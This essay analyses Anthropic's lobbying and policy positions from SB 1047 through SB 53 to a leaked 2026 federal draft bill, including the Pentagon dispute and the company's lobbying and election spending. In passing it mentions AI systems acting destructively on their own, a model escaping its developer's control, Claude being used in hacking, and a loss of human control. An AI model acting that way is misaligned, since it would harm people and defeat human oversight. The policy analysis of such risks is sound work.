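Most of these changes would have helped Anthropic's business. That alone proves little about its motives, since almost any limit on a regulator helps the companies it regulates. The request to remove checks on cloud customers is the hardest to explain on safety grounds. Knowing who is buying enough computing power to train a dangerous model is clearly useful for safety, and Anthropic objected that the rule was redundant and unrelated to developers. Critics suspect that Anthropic made the request to serve Amazon's interests,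 but they have published no document that shows this. Anthropic still cautiously supported the bill after the committee kept the checks.

Some critics also overstate parts of the letter, writing that Anthropic opposed all pre-harm enforcement, opposed mandatory SSPs and wanted to remove whistleblower protection. Anthropic's version would have made SSPs mandatory but left their contents to the company. The state could still have acted before any harm in the three situations in the table's first row, and employees would have kept a narrower form of whistleblower protection.

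Their better objection concerns deterrence. They ask why the law should wait for a catastrophe before judging an AI company's precautions, when it punishes reckless driving whether or not anyone gets hurt. A company also can't pay damages larger than its worth, and no lawsuit can repair a permanent loss of human control. Anthropic had warned that AI systems might act destructively on their own, and wrote in the same letter that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage such risks. If the company believed this, it had a strong reason to want someone outside the industry to judge the plans in advance.

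Anthropic's objection to the Frontier Model Division bears directly on the claim that building models earns a say over policy. The company wrote that the agencies "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models," using its own knowledge of the technology as a reason for officials to have less power over labs. Almost no public body could meet this standard, because governments do not train frontier models. California could have hired people with that experience, as the UK's AI safety institute did.

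The argument that standards were immature holds up better. A month later, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years," once best practices were clearer. In June 2026, slightly earlier than that, it called for mandatory testing and for government power to block a release. This suggests that its caution in 2024 was at least partly sincere. But Anthropic had also forecast that serious misuse was possible within one to three years, so the stricter rules might have come after the danger arose.

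### The August letter and the veto

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill looked "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." Some critics say this understates how much the company got, because they count most of its requests as fully or partly met. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but that the company was not certain of this.

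Amodei still had two concerns about enforcement. Developers would have to undergo audits, and a state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred. Amodei thought these burdens would be manageable if officials were sensible, and he told Newsom that compliance was feasible "for companies like ours."

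Only a developer could offer that last assurance from its own experience. An advocacy group could argue that the costs were bearable, but it would not have to pay them. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, so Anthropic's letter made it harder to argue that no serious lab could accept it. But Anthropic wasn't alone, as Elon Musk, who founded the rival lab xAI, also praised the bill. So did more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an account by the bill's supporters.

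Whether Anthropic endorsed the bill is still disputed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated the company's August letter as support, and the bill's campaigners listed Anthropic among those who thought it good on balance. Critics note that the subject line of Anthropic's July letter said "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", while the August one gave only the bill's number and author. They say that a California governor's staff sort letters by the position in the subject line, so the August letter may not have counted as support. Its text leans fairly clearly toward support, but it never asked Newsom to sign the bill, and it listed concerns that he could have used to justify a veto.

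Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技 published in Chinese translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He had concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and he thought Anthropic was still too small to be that company. He spent weeks on the problem, drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with the bill's author and wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Amodei was unwilling to weaken it further for them. He also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

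This account is consistent with the letters and makes it less likely that Anthropic simply wanted the bill to fail. Amodei adds that one investor made extreme threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright. But he is describing his own motives two years later, and critics explain the same events differently. They think Anthropic weakened the bill as far as it could and then gave it just enough support to satisfy its staff. Public documents don't show which explanation is right.

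Anthropic had the attention of SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, and a call with Governor Newsom. It also changed the bill's text, which is the clearest documented case of a frontier lab rewriting a safety bill, although other opponents were also pressing Wiener to weaken it. Anthropic's favorable assessment did not persuade Newsom, who vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The company's measurable effect was therefore limited to reducing the powers the bill would have given the state.

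### Whether SB 53 was already Anthropic's own practice

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill based on the report of Newsom's expert working group. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, this time without ambiguity. The company said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It was the first large AI company to back the bill, and KQED reported that its support might help win over Newsom while large business and technology groups remained opposed. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after the endorsement.

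SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than the amended SB 1047 was. Companies largely write their own frameworks and are barred from lying about following them, and California created no Frontier Model Division. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, the same period Anthropic had requested and failed to get a year earlier. New York later chose 72 hours for its RAISE Act, so a shorter deadline was also workable.

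The new law also omits the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have burdened developers most, shared liability for a catastrophe. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers weakened the bill by trading away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed who counted as a protected whistleblower. This change was also in the direction Anthropic had wanted in 2024, though that does not show that Anthropic asked for it again.

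Anthropic therefore backed a bill that required little it was not already doing. The endorsement still had value because the law binds competitors that might otherwise publish weaker frameworks or none. Binding them also suited Anthropic, which already had a framework and staff to run it. Supporting SB 53 is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a rule that constrained it more than its rivals.

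Amodei disputes this reading. In 凤凰网科技's translation of his December post, he writes that Anthropic drafted a stronger version earlier in the process, that this draft became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. Anthropic had asked for little more than transparency in its public proposal of July 2025, so if his account is right, the company was tougher in private than in public, the reverse of what its critics allege. The draft, or Wiener's account of it, would show how much more Anthropic wanted.

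Amodei's account also complicates the case for building. In his telling, Anthropic's support was not enough in either 2024 or 2025, and a bill could be only as strong as some less willing company would tolerate. A frontier lab can help negotiate, because it knows which rules a developer can accept and can talk to its competitors. Anthropic tried this in 2024 and failed, and the 2025 bill passed after somebody weakened it enough for another company to accept.

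### The dispute in 2026

The argument intensified in October 2026, after the press obtained draft federal legislation that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode AI, one of the groups behind both California bills, wrote that the company was still not addressing the central criticism. His nine examples ranged from Anthropic's computing deals to the draft bill. Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

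Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Outsiders can check some items against public documents, statements or events, while others depend mainly on what Anthropic says about itself.

| | Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's costly choices |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | The 2026 RSP's loss of its unilateral commitments; a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models; a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration; a remark that safety is impossible "from second place"; the draft federal bill | Backing SB 53; the June policy essay; the clash with the Department of War; support for export controls; detailed safety reports; a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund |
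| Mainly Anthropic's own account | An in-house chip team; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Arguing for a stronger SB 53; the commercial cost of delaying Mythos; attempts to build bioweapons that it says its safeguards blocked; refusing sales to companies under Chinese control |

The two men disagree more about what these facts mean than about the facts themselves. Amodei described the chips, the computing deals and the use of AI in research as ordinary business, and defended the changes to the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them. These three concessions concern what the company told or proposed to officials, where the critics'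 charge about advocacy is strongest.

Amodei's own list is better evidence of sincerity than of policy influence. For example, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He estimated that this delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The June release is public, but the size of the lead and the revenue lost are his estimates. If they are right, the company gave up something valuable for safety, which gives officials more reason to believe its warnings but doesn't show that any law changed as a result.

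Amodei also told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company attempting it is at the frontier, and said he had learned this repeatedly. He gave examples of what Anthropic did from that position, but none of a comparable effort that failed because the company was further from the frontier.

A month later, a much larger group rejected Anthropic's account of itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18 ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm had cosponsored SB 1047, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement.

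The claim about safety pledges can be partly checked. Anthropic did drop its central promise in February 2026, but it announced and explained the new policy, so "quietly" isn't a fair description of that change. The word better describes some earlier edits. Critics have documented commitments that disappeared from previous versions and that the company's list of changes didn't mention.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is vaguer, and the statement gives no example. The signatories include the leaders of PauseAI, which wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating it. They also include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models. People who want a pause mostly complain that Anthropic's proposals are too weak. Some defenders of open models make the opposite complaint, that the company wants strict rules to crush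 cheaper competitors. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) describes a wave of such attacks after Amodei's December post. Both complaints could be true of different provisions, but they imply different lobbying. The letters on SB 1047 fit the first complaint better, because Anthropic asked for a narrower bill with a weaker regulator.

That December post was a reply to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, who had written that Anthropic must now accept being judged by its actions. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has biases. He asks critics not to dismiss its views reflexively, because the company has learned how rules work in practice by training and releasing models. His example is whether a government should be able to block a model at its own discretion or should have to justify the decision, for instance in court. He argues that agencies with unlimited discretion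 often become lax, while those that must explain themselves are more rigorous. This may be right, but it is a claim about how agencies behave, and training AI models gives a company no special knowledge of that.

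## Anthropic in Washington since 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most rules aimed at AI models and automated decisions, and the package offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate's version would instead have denied some federal broadband funds to states that kept regulating AI.

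Amodei attacked the moratorium in a *New York Times* article on June 5. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports that he called it shortsighted and overbroad because AI was advancing too fast for such a long freeze. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that the leading labs already published safety policies but that no federal statute required them to. The *Financial Times* reported that month that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Anthropic was therefore opposing Amazon and Google, two of its large investors.

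On July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but most of the credit belongs to others. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, followed in June. State legislators, child-safety groups and nonprofits such as Encode also campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, made the decisive move when she abandoned a five-year compromise she had negotiated with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. Her stated concerns were children's safety online and musicians' control over their voices, which were not Anthropic's issues.

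The count also overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. Amodei's article showed senators that a leading AI company could accept state laws, but the moratorium would probably have failed without the article. Amodei did not claim otherwise, and wrote in an October 2025 statement published by Anthropic that "many other organizations" had also opposed the provision.

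The idea of blocking state AI laws soon returned. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

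### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's support for state laws put it at odds with the White House. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark had described his fear of AI.

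The economic argument behind this charge holds even if Anthropic is sincere. Writing a safety plan, hiring evaluators and paying lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A lab with billions in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but a startup might decide not to train a large model at all. Large labs also help write the rules, which then tend to require what those labs already do. SB 53, for example, largely required what Anthropic was already doing.

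Developers of open models have a further objection. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes the weights can do none of this to copies other people have downloaded. A rule requiring every developer to be able to shut down its model would therefore favor closed models like Claude, even if the wording were neutral. A fixed threshold based on computing power can also cover more developers as training gets cheaper. Sacks has since argued that such safeguards could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

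Amodei's main reply was that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. The exemption addresses much of the complaint about startups but less of the complaint about open models, since a large company that publishes its model weights still has to comply.

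He also cited decisions that cost Anthropic money, above all its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, a step he said no other frontier lab had taken. The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for restricting chip exports to China, because those restrictions also keep hardware from its Chinese competitors.

Sacks's case is weakest on the state "frenzy." State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots for children. Even California's frontier safety bills came from advocacy groups, and Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the first of them in the summer of 2024.

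### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's models also made it a government supplier. In July 2025 it won a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and Claude was already running on classified networks. Few think tanks have such close ties to the government. But a government that buys a company's products or controls where the company can sell them can also punish it.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic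 asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The firm writes that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This complicates the case for building frontier models. Anthropic can offer safeguards because it controls Claude, and the government treated that control as a reason to distrust the company.

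The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models had a more immediate effect. They led to the models "going dark" and a scramble to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Commerce gave a safety reason, so the controls may not have been punishment, but they showed that officials could stop a lab's sales within days. Officials can cut a nonprofit's grants, but most nonprofits have no product to block.

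The Pentagon dispute has probably made Anthropic more credible to people who doubted that it would risk government business for a principle, but the company did not get the restrictions it asked for.

### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic's federal lobbying spending has grown quickly from a small base. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than either OpenAI or Nvidia. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.99 million in the second.

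Among the large technology companies, Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts their total at nearly $6 million. POGO seems to count more broadly, since its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the companies' separately reported figures add up to $4.4 million.

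Anthropic has put far more money into elections. It twice gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. That $40 million is more than the roughly $37 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, by POGO's count.

Opponents of state regulation have more to spend. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light national rules in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has separately set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

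The two sides opposed each other in the New York congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him and that a group linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The field was crowded, so the attacks may not have decided the result. Still, legislators considering a similar bill now know that sponsoring it could make them a target, and that Anthropic's money may not be enough to get them elected.

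These sums are weaker evidence of priorities than they seem. A federal lobbying report lists the subjects a company raised and the offices it contacted, but not the company's position or how it divided the money among subjects. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's subjects included AI safety standards, export controls, cybersecurity, defense procurement and AI in health care. Commerce had just taken its models offline, so some of the $1.97 million presumably went toward getting them back. Nobody outside the company can tell how much went toward stricter safety rules. The gifts to Public First Action are clearer evidence that Anthropic wants such rules, because the group campaigns for them.

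Lobbying spending is weak evidence of influence, because companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Nvidia and Anthropic took opposite sides on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million. The White House reversed its ban on the sales, as Nvidia wanted, but Nvidia's importance to the US economy may have counted for more than the extra $1.8 million it spent.

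Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, told Fortune (2026) that companies spend this way to "buy access and influence." Access is much easier to document than influence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. That same quarter, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the federal debate as moving fast and "largely without its input."

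### The leaked federal bill

By the fall of 2026, Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a 37-page draft AI safety bill, which Politico revealed on October 16. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in Anthropic's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the bill's main requirements. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to evaluate their models every 180 days. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade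 a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The court could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In return, states would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

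In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state rules with anything weaker than its framework (Quartz, 2026), so the dispute was over whether the draft met that standard.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | Anthropic's position after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Government can block or deter a dangerous deployment | Commerce must convince a court | Supports blocking on safety grounds, with a meaningful test in court |
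| Evaluators | Independent | Register with Commerce; labs may pay them, but not based on results | Should work inside labs with access similar to employees' |
| State laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as strong | Lose force on disclosure, incidents, evaluation and suspending models | Federal law should mainly set a minimum |

The bill's critics thought it was far too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Shakeel Hashim (2026), editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, credits the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. But the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

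Critics objected most strongly to the court procedure. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model might become harder than under existing law.

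Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

On preemption, Cimino said federal law should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a stronger national standard. He added that some members of Congress will not support a safety bill that leaves every state free to regulate. He promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the draft but still inadequate, because he did not consider the draft a very strong federal standard. He also took it as a very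 bad sign that Anthropic had offered the draft as a template, because this suggested the company would accept a compromise he now found unacceptable.

Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking models to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz answered that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterward, and noted that even workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wrote that the government had already done roughly what he proposed to Fable 5 in June, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

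Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about speed, since a court could hear the developer's objections soon after a temporary order. But Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable after its year of dealings with the Pentagon and Commerce. Hashim read the draft as self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. If he is right, Anthropic asked for weaker safety measures because it was vulnerable as a supplier.

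Cimino defended the damage and casualty thresholds by noting that they came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a political compromise and that safety advocates could now win a better one. Hashim also thought that Congress was open to stronger rules after a summer of incidents with AI systems, and that a weak law could forestall them. Anthropic's reputation for safety adds to this risk, because a lawmaker can cite its draft as proof that nothing stricter is needed.

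Four days after Politico's story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill. On November 30, Amodei published five principles for legislation. In his December 7 post, he said that Anthropic would support laws based on them, including mandatory testing and audits, waiting periods to slow AI building better AI, and the power to hold back a model on safety grounds. He also wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor for the states, according to the translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

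He also said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete bill, and that the bill's preemption language was too broad. He maintained that the company's position had not changed, but Anthropic's written request had. The pressure came largely from people at Encode, LawAI and small publications, none of which trains frontier models.

Congress has yet to adopt either version. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but the White House may resist one.
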